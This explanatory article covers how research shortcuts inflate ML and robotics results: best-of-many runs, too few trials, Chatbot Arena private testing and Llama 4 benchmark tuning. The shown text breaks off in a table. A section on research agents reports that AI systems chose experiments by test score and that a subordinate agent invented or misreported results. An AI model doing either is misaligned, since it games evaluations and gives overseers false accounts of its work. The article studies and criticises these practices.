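# Common methodological shortcuts in robotics and machine-learning papers, and how they inflate reported results

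## What a reported result is and how it can be inflated

Most machine-learning and robotics papers follow a pattern that Trosten describes in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*. The paper presents a new method, evaluates it on a few well-known public datasets, and reports that it performs much better than everything published before, which makes it worth publishing. The case for the method therefore rests on the gap between its score and the older ones. That gap can be inflated even when every number comes from a real experiment. For example, the researchers may have picked the best of several attempts, run too few trials, or compared their method with an older one that they had made little effort to tune.

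Shared tests were themselves a reform. In 1988 Paul Cohen and Adele Howe complained that AI researchers rarely published any evaluation of their algorithms' performance. According to *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), shared tests spread in the 1980s through a public repository of datasets and through challenges sponsored by two US government agencies, and they are now the core of most empirical papers.

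### How a score comes about

Suppose a robot arm has to put cups on a shelf. A *policy* is the learned program that turns the robot's observations, such as camera images and joint angles, into movements. Many recent policies are *vision-language-action models*, large models that take camera images and a written instruction ("put the blue cup on the top shelf") and output movements. The *method* is whatever the authors propose, whether an algorithm, a model or a training recipe. Here it might be a new way of learning from recordings of people steering the arm by remote control.

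The researchers train a model on the recordings to get a policy. They choose some settings, called *hyperparameters*, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The result also depends on chance, because training starts from random values and shuffles the recordings. A number called the *random seed* fixes both the starting values and the order. A *run* is one complete training or evaluation with one seed. During training, the software saves copies of the partly trained model, called *checkpoints*, and any of them could serve as the final policy.

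Researchers choose among these checkpoints and settings using a *validation set*, say 100 arrangements of cups, on which they may try out policies as often as they like. The *test set* is a different 100 arrangements that they keep aside for the final score, and it should play no part in training or choosing the policy. *Leakage* occurs when information about the test arrangements reaches the model anyway, through the recordings or through the researchers' own decisions.

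A *trial* is one attempt by the policy at one task, on a physical robot or in simulation. The *success rate* is the share of trials that meet a stated criterion, such as the cup standing upright on the shelf after the gripper lets go. A *benchmark* fixes the tasks and the scoring rule so that different groups can compare their policies.

The outcome is a table like this one, with invented numbers. Each benchmark score is the percentage of successes in 100 trials.

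| Method | Shelf | Drawer | Table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method A | 66 | 60 | 84 | 70 |
| Older method B | 75 | 63 | 87 | 75 |
| New method | **80** | **70** | **90** | **80** |

The two older methods are the *baselines*. Bold type marks the best score in each column. If nobody has reported a higher score than theirs, the authors will call their method the *state of the art*. They may add an *ablation*, in which they remove or swap one component, such as the camera on the robot's wrist, and see how far the score falls.

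Real tables look similar, but the top scores are often closer together. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks. OpenVLA, a widely cited vision-language-action model, scored 84.7%, 88.4%, 79.2% and 53.7% on the four groups. The best published scores, excluding policies refined by reinforcement learning, are 99.8%, 100%, 99.5% and 98.8%, each from a different policy. When scores are this close to 100%, a very small error can decide which policy ranks first.

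### True gap, bias and chance

Trosten points out that authors who write that their method "outperforms the state of the art" on some type of task are generalising about all tasks of that type, all the methods that are currently best at any of them, and all the policies that training could have produced from different random starts. They have usually observed only one run of the new method, a few baselines and a few datasets.

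So it helps to separate what they want to know from what they measured. Call the *true gap* the difference in success rate that they would find if they could test both methods on every arrangement of the kind the benchmark samples, average over a great many seeds, and give both methods equal care. Then

reported gap = true gap + bias + chance error

If researchers repeated the whole study many times in the same way, *bias* would push the results in the same direction each time, while *chance error* would average out to zero.

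Choosing the best run is the most obvious source of bias. Suppose that the new method is no better than method B, and that five of its checkpoints all have a true success rate of 75% on the shelf benchmark. If the researchers give each checkpoint 100 trials and report only the highest score, that score will be about 80% on average. Selection alone could therefore produce the five-point lead in the shelf column. This is *selection bias*, the upward error that arises when researchers report a result because it was high. Bias can also come from the baseline. If poor tuning lowers the baseline's score by five points, the gap widens as much as it would if the new method had improved by five points.

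Running too few trials makes a result more uncertain but doesn't bias it upwards. Suppose two policies have the same true success rate of 75%, and each gets 100 trials, with no selective reporting. The new policy will come out at least five points ahead in nearly a quarter of such experiments, and at least five points behind just as often. The mistake is reporting the gap without showing how uncertain it is. The usual way to show this is a *confidence interval*, a range computed so that it contains the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments. For 80 successes in 100 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%. *Statistical power* is the chance that an experiment detects a real difference of a given size. If the true rates were 75% and 80%, an experiment with 100 trials per policy would detect the difference, at the customary 5% significance threshold, only about 13% of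 the time.

Selection can turn chance error into bias. If researchers publish the experiments that came out well by chance and keep tuning after the ones that came out badly, the published gaps will be too large on average, even though no individual experiment was biased.

Some shortcuts exaggerate what a result shows without changing the reported number. An 80% success rate on 100 simulated shelves may be accurate and still be poor evidence that the robot can tidy a kitchen. Liao and colleagues call a dataset together with its scoring rule a *learning problem*, and the broader problem it represents, such as "image classification", a *task*. A result has *internal validity* if the comparison on the learning problem is sound, and *external validity* if success there carries over to the task. Bias and chance error weaken internal validity, while overclaiming means assuming external validity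 without showing it.

An older example, discussed in Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), is a well-known paper that reported "dermatologist-level" classification of skin cancer. The classifier had reached a low error rate on test images drawn from the same source as its training images, whereas a dermatologist has to handle whatever cases patients bring in. Even a fully accurate score would not justify the term "dermatologist-level". Such a mismatch is fairly easy to catch. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) advises reviewers to ask whether the wording fits the reported statistics: if a method loses on a substantial fraction of tasks, researchers should not write that it "significantly outperforms" its competitors.

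These categories can overlap. If authors test on ten benchmarks and report only the six best results, the six scores are accurate, but their average is biased upward and the abstract very likely overclaims.

### Shortcuts, fraud and intent

Fraud means inventing trials or altering their results, and none of the shortcuts above requires either. But a researcher can still deceive readers with real data, for example by training fifty policies and presenting the luckiest as typical. Trosten includes this kind of deliberate cherry-picking among the practices that many researchers consider a moral grey area.

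Results are often inflated without anyone intending it. A doctoral student might spend three months tuning a new method, because that is the research project, and one afternoon running the baseline with the settings from its original paper. This puts the baseline at a disadvantage, and the student may never notice. The bias is as large as if it were deliberate, and readers of the finished paper can seldom tell whether it was, so it makes sense to judge the result rather than the motive. Lipton and Steinhardt took the same approach. They drew several of their bad examples from their own papers, and wrote that showing one of the patterns they criticized neither makes a paper bad nor indicts its authors.

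### Why researchers take shortcuts

Trosten calls beating every competitor on the standard benchmarks "a golden ticket to publication", regardless of the work's novelty or likely impact. Reviewers reinforce this when they ask authors to add more baselines or compare with the latest state of the art (SOTA). *Position* argues that these requests, though they sound rigorous, can push authors to pursue a fragile lead in the rankings instead of explaining what their method contributes. In robot manipulation, according to Jiang and colleagues, authors choose which benchmarks to report and tune their methods to lead on those, so new papers "almost always claim SOTA on every benchmark they report".

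Lipton and Steinhardt note that conference review usually has a single round. A reviewer who rejects a flawed paper with strong numbers has no assurance that the authors will fix the flaw before submitting the paper elsewhere, or that the next reviewer will notice it, and may conclude that accepting the paper is the best option. Money is also a factor, since investors have sometimes funded a start-up on the basis of a single paper. In Lipton's experience, investors are drawn to research that the press has covered. Lipton and Steinhardt admit that the direction of causation is hard to establish here, and the evidence is one researcher's impression.

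*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) draws on earlier work showing that selection by publication can spread weaker research practices through a field even without deliberate misconduct. Roughly, groups whose habits produce more publishable results publish more, and newcomers learn from them. Benchmark scores also steer the field they measure. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) calls benchmarks "the rulers of AI, in both senses of the word". According to the article, a poor showing on a 1987 speech benchmark helped dry up interest and funding for years, and a 2012 win on the image benchmark ImageNet started the deep-learning boom.

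Picking the best run keeps a comparison fair only if it biases both results equally, so that the biases cancel in the subtraction in the equation above. Some defend the current habits by arguing that the comparison is still fair if everybody picks their best run. Trosten replies that the biases are not equal, since the habits differ between laboratories and between individuals.

Another argument, suggested by readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts, is that a faster, noisier literature might make more progress than a slow, clean one. Lipton and Steinhardt concede that the 2012 ImageNet winner is a good example. It combined several techniques with no ablations, and some later proved unnecessary, but the result was so important and the experiments so demanding that waiting was perhaps not worth it. They reply that careful practice often takes only a few extra days of experiments and better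 writing. That is persuasive for small models, but less so where one more run means weeks of computing or a person resetting cups by hand. Trosten grants that individual researchers often lack the resources and that institutions, publishers and reviewers would have to change too.

### The catalogues

In one of several attempts to list the shortcuts, Lipton and Steinhardt named four patterns in 2018: passing off speculation as explanation, failing to identify where a gain came from, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. Only the second concerns the scores directly, while the other three mostly affect how readers interpret them.

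Three years later, Liao and colleagues did a wider review of 107 survey papers from computer vision, language processing, recommender systems, reinforcement learning and other areas. They found the same failures recurring in fields that share few datasets or methods. Because the 107 papers are themselves critical analyses, the review is good evidence that the failures are widespread across fields, but it is little help in estimating what share of ordinary papers have them.

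Trosten listed eight questionable practices and looked for six of them in ten highly cited papers from a leading computer-vision conference, published between 2016 and 2020. All ten reported scores with no measure of uncertainty and no significance test, though seven came with open code. The survey was small, with one person judging ten papers, but those papers were among the most influential in the field.

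*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Gavin Leech and colleagues, 2024) has the longest list, with 44 practices in its current version, and focuses on language models.

In 2026, the robotics researcher Chris Paxton published a satirical catalogue of ways to fake a robotics result. He makes one of the underlying complaints seriously in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, where he points out that there are many simulated benchmarks, each with subtleties that favour some methods over others, so researchers can easily choose the subset on which their own model does best. He also mentions an example from outside robotics, the apparent tuning of Meta's Llama 4 language model for a public ranking. In the satirical guide, Paxton grants that most robot results are real and that a team's use of these tricks does not prove its model is weak. The same is true of the shortcuts in every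 catalogue here. A shortcut makes the reported gap weaker evidence than it looked, but does not show how large the true gap is.

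## Reporting the best of many runs

Running the same experiment several times and reporting the best result raises a score without improving the method. A reader can estimate the increase with simple arithmetic, which is not true of most shortcuts.

### Why the best score keeps rising

Suppose researchers train the same cup-shelving policy ten times, changing only the random seed, and the scores have a mean of 75% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single run has about a 16% chance of reaching 80%. Ten runs have about an 82% chance of producing at least one such score, because the probability that all ten fall short is 0.841^10, or about 0.18.

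The same reasoning gives the average height of the best score. Write *s* for the standard deviation and *N* for the number of runs. Then

expected best score = mean + *c* × *s*

where *c* depends only on *N*:

| Number of runs (*N*) | *c* | Points added if *s* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |

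The best of the ten runs will therefore score 82.7% on average, although the method succeeds 75% of the time. The formula also explains the five-point lead in the earlier example of five equally good checkpoints. Luck alone gives an *s* of 4.3 points over 100 trials, and 1.16 × 4.3 is about 5.

Most of the rise comes from the first few runs. A researcher who repeats a disappointing experiment twice and keeps the best of the three results gains 0.85*s*, while going from ten runs to twenty adds only a third of *s*.

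Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the expected maximum of two or more independent scores exceeds the mean whenever the scores vary at all, whatever their distribution. The figures in the table, however, assume a normal distribution and independent runs. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so picking the best of twenty may inflate the result only as much as picking the best of a few independent runs. If a policy already succeeds 98% of the time, its best run can exceed that rate by at most two percentage points.

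Reporting the maximum also favours erratic methods. Suppose two methods both average 75%, but *s* is 2 points for one and 5 for the other. With ten runs each, the best result will be about 78.1% for the steadier method and 82.7% for the more erratic one. Unequal numbers of runs make this worse. If researchers run their own method fifty times and the baseline once, and *s* is 5 for both, they can expect their method to lead by about 11 points even if the two are equally good.

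The best-known warning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a reward. Peter Henderson and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, with identical hyperparameters and different seeds. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two average learning curves differed so much that a reader could have taken them for two different algorithms. Henderson and colleagues also complained that papers quite often reported only the top few of several trials. (How many seeds a fair comparison needs is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

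### What researchers choose among

Part of the difference between runs with different seeds can be real. One seed might yield a policy that truly succeeds 82% of the time when the average across seeds is 75%. A company that installs this policy on its robots benefits from the higher success rate, but another laboratory that trains from scratch with the published method should still expect 75%. Papers usually make claims about the method, so reporting 82% overstates the result even though the score is accurate for that one policy.

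Selection among checkpoints is easier to overlook. A long training run can leave dozens of them, and their scores often fluctuate. If researchers evaluate them all on the test set and report the highest score, they may write only "we report the best checkpoint", which sounds routine.

Tuning hyperparameters is a normal part of developing a method, but even a modest search produces many scores. Four learning rates, three batch sizes and three network sizes make 36 combinations. With three seeds per combination and five checkpoints per run, the researchers have 540 scores to choose from, though these are far from independent. Some settings really are better than others, but if the researchers choose by test score, some of the winner's lead will be luck.

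With language models, researchers can also vary the wording of the prompt. Rewording an instruction takes a minute and requires no training, so a researcher can try thirty versions in an afternoon without thinking of them as thirty experiments. On a larger scale, companies choose among whole models. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer typically finishes a project with several candidates of similar overall quality, each stronger on different tasks.

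### Choosing on one set and testing on another

There is nothing wrong with picking the best candidate. The bias comes from reporting the same score that decided the choice.

Suppose the researchers choose the checkpoint with the highest validation score of those five, about 80%, and run only that one on the test set. The luck that raised its validation score doesn't affect the test, so its expected test score is its true success rate, 75%. If one checkpoint really had been better than the others, the researchers would probably have chosen it, and the test score would have reflected the improvement.

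This works only if the test result doesn't influence the choice. If the researchers are disappointed by 75%, change a setting and test again, they are using the test set as a second validation set. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) therefore say in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that researchers should use the test set only once, for the final evaluation.

Even a clean test measures only the policy or program that the researchers chose, not what someone else would get by following the same idea. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, measured that difference on 18 tabular classification tasks. They wrote short descriptions of ideas for improving a standard classifier, such as a rule for dropping some input features, and had AI coding agents write five separate programs for each idea. They picked the idea whose five programs did best on average, kept its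 top-scoring program, and scored it again on new data. They also had agents write twelve more programs for each idea. The table gives the average gain over the unmodified classifier, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Coding agent | Chosen program, on the data used to choose it | Chosen program, on new data | Fresh programs for the same idea, on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to four model calls | about 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
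| Free to read and edit files over many turns | about 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The gain in the middle column comes from a proper test on separate data, but more than half of it disappeared when agents wrote the program again from the same description. A few tasks account for most of the average advantage, and on the median task the chosen program beat the fresh ones by only about 0.03 points. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that an AI judge considered faithful to the idea, removing a single task cut the second agent's average advantage from 0.33 points to 0.01. Part of the drop from the first column to the second may also come from a change in the amount of training data. The theory predicts this pattern, but the sizes may be quite different in other settings.

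To support a claim about a method, researchers should repeat the whole procedure, including tuning and selection, with several seeds. They can then report the average test score.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed case of selection among whole models concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses these "battles" to compute an Arena score for each model. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of their battles, excluding ties.

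Singh and colleagues combined several datasets covering 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers, and found that the site let some companies test several unreleased variants at once and publish only the one they preferred. The evidence for private testing comes from a much smaller sample of 5,864 battles, which the researchers collected between January and March 2025 with an automated script that asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They used the replies to attribute 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's total rises to 43 if the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images is included. A few of these attributions may be mistaken, because models can be wrong about their own origin. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a competing developer that had submitted its own models and suspected that they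 were appearing in too few battles.

Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's variants, so they estimated the benefit of private testing in two ways, one of which was a simulation. In the simulation, choosing the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points. A summary box in the paper still gives a figure of about 100 points from ten variants.

The other was a live experiment. They submitted two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

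LMArena, the organisation behind the site, disputed much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argued that the difference between the two identical copies was ordinary statistical noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is true, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable when each score is uncertain by about 20 points. But a company can exploit that noise if it is allowed to keep the higher score. The experiment shows that this opportunity existed, though one pair of copies is too few to estimate the average gain reliably.

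LMArena also said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, and that the true effect was only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That figure is far below the simulation's 50 points because the two calculations rest on different assumptions. LMArena's figure is for identical variants, whose scores differ only through luck in the voting. Singh and colleagues also worked out that case and got 17.7 points for 50 variants, but their formula is an approximation that overestimates the effect. Multiplying their own estimate of the voting error, 6.3 points, by the 2.25 from the table above gives about 14 points, which is close to LMArena's 11.

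The larger figure assumes that the variants differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the site, objects that this mixes chance error, which shrinks as votes accumulate, with the benefit of finding the better variant. The note considers that benefit useful and says that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

Much of this objection is correct. In another example from Singh and colleagues, the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant receives 3,000 votes. The best observed score should then be about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points reflect a real advantage with Arena voters, and about 4 are luck. If the company releases that variant, its Arena score is nearly accurate for the model people will use.

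The comparison between companies is still unfair. A developer that tests 50 variants is more likely to find one that voters like than a developer that submits only one. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing more variants let a weaker family of models overtake a stronger one. The size of the advantage depends on how much real variants differ in score. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B makes that plausible, but it is a single pair.

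Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every tested variant's score permanently and to limit the number of private variants. The site has adopted neither proposal. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force in April 2026, still lets providers test several variants anonymously, receive the results privately, and withdraw variants. As a new safeguard, if a company releases a model after testing it anonymously, the site marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

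New votes reduce the error caused by luck in the old ones. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would leave about 60% of the original error. The new votes don't remove the advantage of having had more variants to choose from.

### Llama 4

The argument that selection helps users depends on the company releasing the model it tested. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that an experimental version of Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. Meta acknowledged in fine print that this was an "experimental chat version" and differed from the model the public could download, according to a news report quoted by Tsai in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

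The site's rules did not explicitly forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and they promised to update their policies. Under the 2026 rules, a provider that wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.

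When the site ranked the downloadable Maverick, it placed the model below several older ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a post on X that put it in 32nd place. The gap between second and 32nd is too large to be explained by luck in the voting. Meta had tuned the experimental version for this kind of contest, so the high score may well have been accurate for that version, which nobody could download.

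Rumours also spread that Meta had trained the models on benchmark test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president of generative AI, said this was "simply not true", as ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

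The two statements are compatible, because a team can pick a different model for each benchmark without training any of them on the test set. LeCun was a senior insider, but he was on bad terms with the company's new AI leadership and had said he had almost nothing to do with its language models after the first Llama. His statement is strong evidence that something was wrong with the results, but it doesn't show how much the scores were inflated.

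Picking a different model for each benchmark inflates the reported scores more than picking one model for all of them, and it produces a row of results that no single model achieved. Suppose a team has ten equally good variants and three benchmarks, each with an *s* of 5 points and independent errors. If the team picks the variant with the best average and reports all its scores, the average will be about 4.4 points too high. If it instead reports the best variant's score on each benchmark, each score and the average will be about 7.7 points too high.

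### AI agents that run experiments

A doctoral student who runs experiments by hand may manage ten attempts before a deadline, while an AI agent can run hundreds overnight. The expected best score rises slowly at large *N*, but it keeps rising. The best of 1,000 independent runs is expected to lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, or 16 points if *s* is 5. The student may also not know how many attempts the agent made.

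Luo and colleagues tested how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which experiment to pursue or report. Both systems plan experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. Luo and colleagues gave them an invented task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen the answers during training.

Luo and colleagues assembled 20 projects from each system's logs, each with five candidate experiments. The candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Luo and colleagues then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and changed nothing else. Each system's own selection step chose among the five candidates 200 times with the original scores and 200 times with the reversed ones. A system that ignored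 test scores would have made much the same choices both times.

| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

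Both systems were clearly choosing by test score, and The AI Scientist v2 did so about half the time even when every other result supported a different choice. Neither system trained its models on test data. The flaw was a design that let the component making the choice see the test results. Developers could fix this by hiding those results until the end. The experiment does not show how much choosing by test score raised the scores in finished papers.

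A more recent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), had more favourable results. The researchers gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. They read the logs and all the code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. The agents tended to start with ambitious claims and abandon them for negative results. Before the experiments, 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would cherry-pick or otherwise massage their results.

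This is encouraging, but it covers only two research questions. A subordinate agent invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check, caught each error. One of the two human reviewers, who had worked on the same question, still thought the results came from "post hoc choices". Both reviewers rejected the papers, largely because of poor experiments and unsupported conclusions.

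The two studies also examined different situations. Luo and colleagues tested a selection step that compared candidates by their scores, while the agents in the later study had an open question and no single number to maximise. An agent trying to raise a benchmark score has much more opportunity to select results that are high by luck, so the later study is weak evidence about such agents.

Selection can also happen among finished papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can have an AI system write many papers cheaply, submit them all for peer review and announce only the acceptances.

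### What to look for in a paper

Readers most need to know how many attempts the researchers made, how they chose among them, and which data they used to choose. A good description might read: "We trained 36 configurations, chose the one with the highest validation success rate, retrained it with five new seeds, and report the mean test success rate of all five." "We report the best result" gives almost none of this information. Readers should look for the same details when a paper reports a "peak success rate" or "best checkpoint", especially if it never mentions a validation set.

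If a paper reports a maximum and also gives *N* and *s*, readers can use the table at the start of this section to estimate how much selection inflated the score. Suppose a new method leads by 4 points, its score is the best of five seeds, and the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points. Selection alone would add about 3.5 points, so the real lead may be close to zero. If the baseline's score is also the best of five and varies about as much, most of the bias cancels. Papers often omit the number of attempts, but the hyperparameter ranges in an appendix can give a rough idea of it.

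Readers often cannot tell from the finished paper alone whether it reports the best of many runs. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for this kind of selection in 200 AI-generated research projects, half of which contained it. Given only the paper, the model was right 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Given the experiment logs and code as well, it was right 70% of the time. The share of affected projects it caught rose from about one-third to about two-thirds, but it still wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean ones.

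## Too few runs or trials to separate a gain from chance

Even researchers who report every result can publish a gain that doesn't exist, because a method can do well by luck in a small experiment.

### Eight successes against five

Suppose a new policy puts a cup on a shelf in 8 of 10 trials, and the baseline does so in 5 of 10. In a results table, 80% against 50% looks like a large improvement. The Wilson interval, a confidence interval that works fairly well for success rates from few trials, runs from about 49% to 94% for the new policy and from about 24% to 76% for the baseline.

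Fisher's exact test compares the two policies directly. If they were equally good, the new policy would get at least 8 of the 13 successes in the 20 trials about 17.5% of the time, and so would the baseline. Adding the two gives a *p-value* of about 0.35, the probability of a split at least this uneven when there is no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* if its p-value is below 0.05. Against a baseline with 5 successes in 10, a new policy would need 10 out of 10 to meet that threshold (p is about 0.03), since 9 out of 10 gives a p-value of 0.14.

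The high p-value doesn't show that the policies are equal. The true gap could well be 30 points, but ten trials per policy are too few to distinguish that from no gap.

Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. Readers often dismiss a difference because of such an overlap, which is too strict. If one method scores 70 ± 3 and another 75 ± 3, with independent errors, the intervals overlap between 72 and 73. But the errors partly cancel, so the interval for the difference is 5 ± 4.2, which excludes zero. An interval or a test for the difference itself is a better check than overlap.

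### How many seeds or trials are enough

Researchers can work out in advance how large an experiment has to be. For a comparison between two methods, each trained with several seeds, the usual formula is

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *s*² / *d*²

Here *n* is the number of seeds per method, *d* is the true gap the researchers want to detect, and *s* is the standard deviation between seeds of the same method. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. With those values, the formula reduces to about 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)².

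Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calculates how many seeds a comparison needs when the standard deviation between training runs is 5 points, roughly what Verma had measured for language models. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of seeds needed. Many papers claim gains of about 2 points from one to three seeds.

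The same reasoning applies to single robot trials. A trial with success probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.21 at 70%. Replacing 2*s*² with the sum of these variances shows that separating a 60% policy from a 70% one takes about 353 trials per policy. Robot-manipulation papers often use only 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026). With 50 trials per policy, the chance of detecting that 10-point gap is about 18%.

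Small experiments also exaggerate the gains they detect. The true gap between those two policies is 10 points, but with 50 trials each, the observed gap has to reach about 19 points to be statistically significant. Any team that finds a significant gain for the new policy will therefore report nearly double the real improvement, or more.

When two policies have success rates in the middle of the range and each gets *n* trials, the gap between them has to be at least about 140/√*n* percentage points to stand out from chance. That is 28 points for 25 trials, 14 points for 100 and 7 points for 400.

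The number of seeds needed depends heavily on *s*, which varies widely between fields. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) gives average variances between seeds for four simulated robot-control environments that correspond to an *s* of about 5 to 6.6 points. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which compares ways of training language models to solve mathematics problems, *s* is only about half a point, so three seeds can be plenty there but almost useless in the robot-control environments.

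The table shows what can be concluded from three seeds. Each row compares a new training method with GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. The intervals use a multiplier of 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three results give a poor estimate of *s*. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Comparison with GRPO | Gap with each seed | Mean gap | 95% interval |
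|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity*, smaller model, six mathematics tests | +2.1, +2.4, +2.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, problems solved on a single attempt | −0.1, +1.0, −0.5 | 0.1 | −1.8 to 2.1 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, problems solved at least once in 256 attempts | +3.4, +4.4, +2.3 | 3.4 | 0.8 to 6.0 |

*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) reports three seeds, and its main experiment used the one with the largest lead on both measures. A reader who saw only that seed would think the method solves 1 point more problems on a single attempt, but it is slightly behind on the other two. Over 256 attempts, the method leads on those seeds as well, though the size of the lead is uncertain.

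Some researchers are careful about how much they infer from only a few runs. *DyJR* (2026) presents its three runs per method as repeated runs, not as a significance test. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends at least ten seeds. With ten, the t multiplier for a 95% confidence interval falls to 2.26.

### Thirty questions and a crowd of new methods

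In early 2025, many groups tried to use reinforcement learning to make small language models better at mathematics. Many started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on the worked solutions of a much larger model. They often reported gains on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions from a US school competition, so one extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

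Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how stable such scores are. They ran each of nine models 20 times on AIME 2024, on the 40 questions of a similar test called AMC 2023, and on a set of 500 questions. A language model generates text partly at random, so the same model solves different questions each time. The seed controlled only this randomness, and the models did not change between runs.

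One paper reports that scores varied by 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the most variation on its two small tests. It calls this a standard deviation, but no standard deviation in its main results table is above 9 points, so the larger figures are probably gaps between the best and worst runs. Even so, a single run on 30 questions could easily show a 10-point gain by chance.

The choice of computer also affected scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points. Part of that variation may be chance. If each cluster's score is an average of ten runs, the highest and lowest of the five would differ by about 4 points even on identical machines.

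They then re-tested the published models under the same conditions, tuning the settings for each model and averaging ten runs on the small tests. These are their scores for the original distilled model and six models that other groups trained from it with reinforcement learning. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
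| R1-Distill-1.5B (the starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 71.5 ± 3.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 3.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 69.2 ± 5.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 79.5 ± 5.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 72.5 ± 5.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 78.8 ± 4.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 76.2 ± 4.6 |

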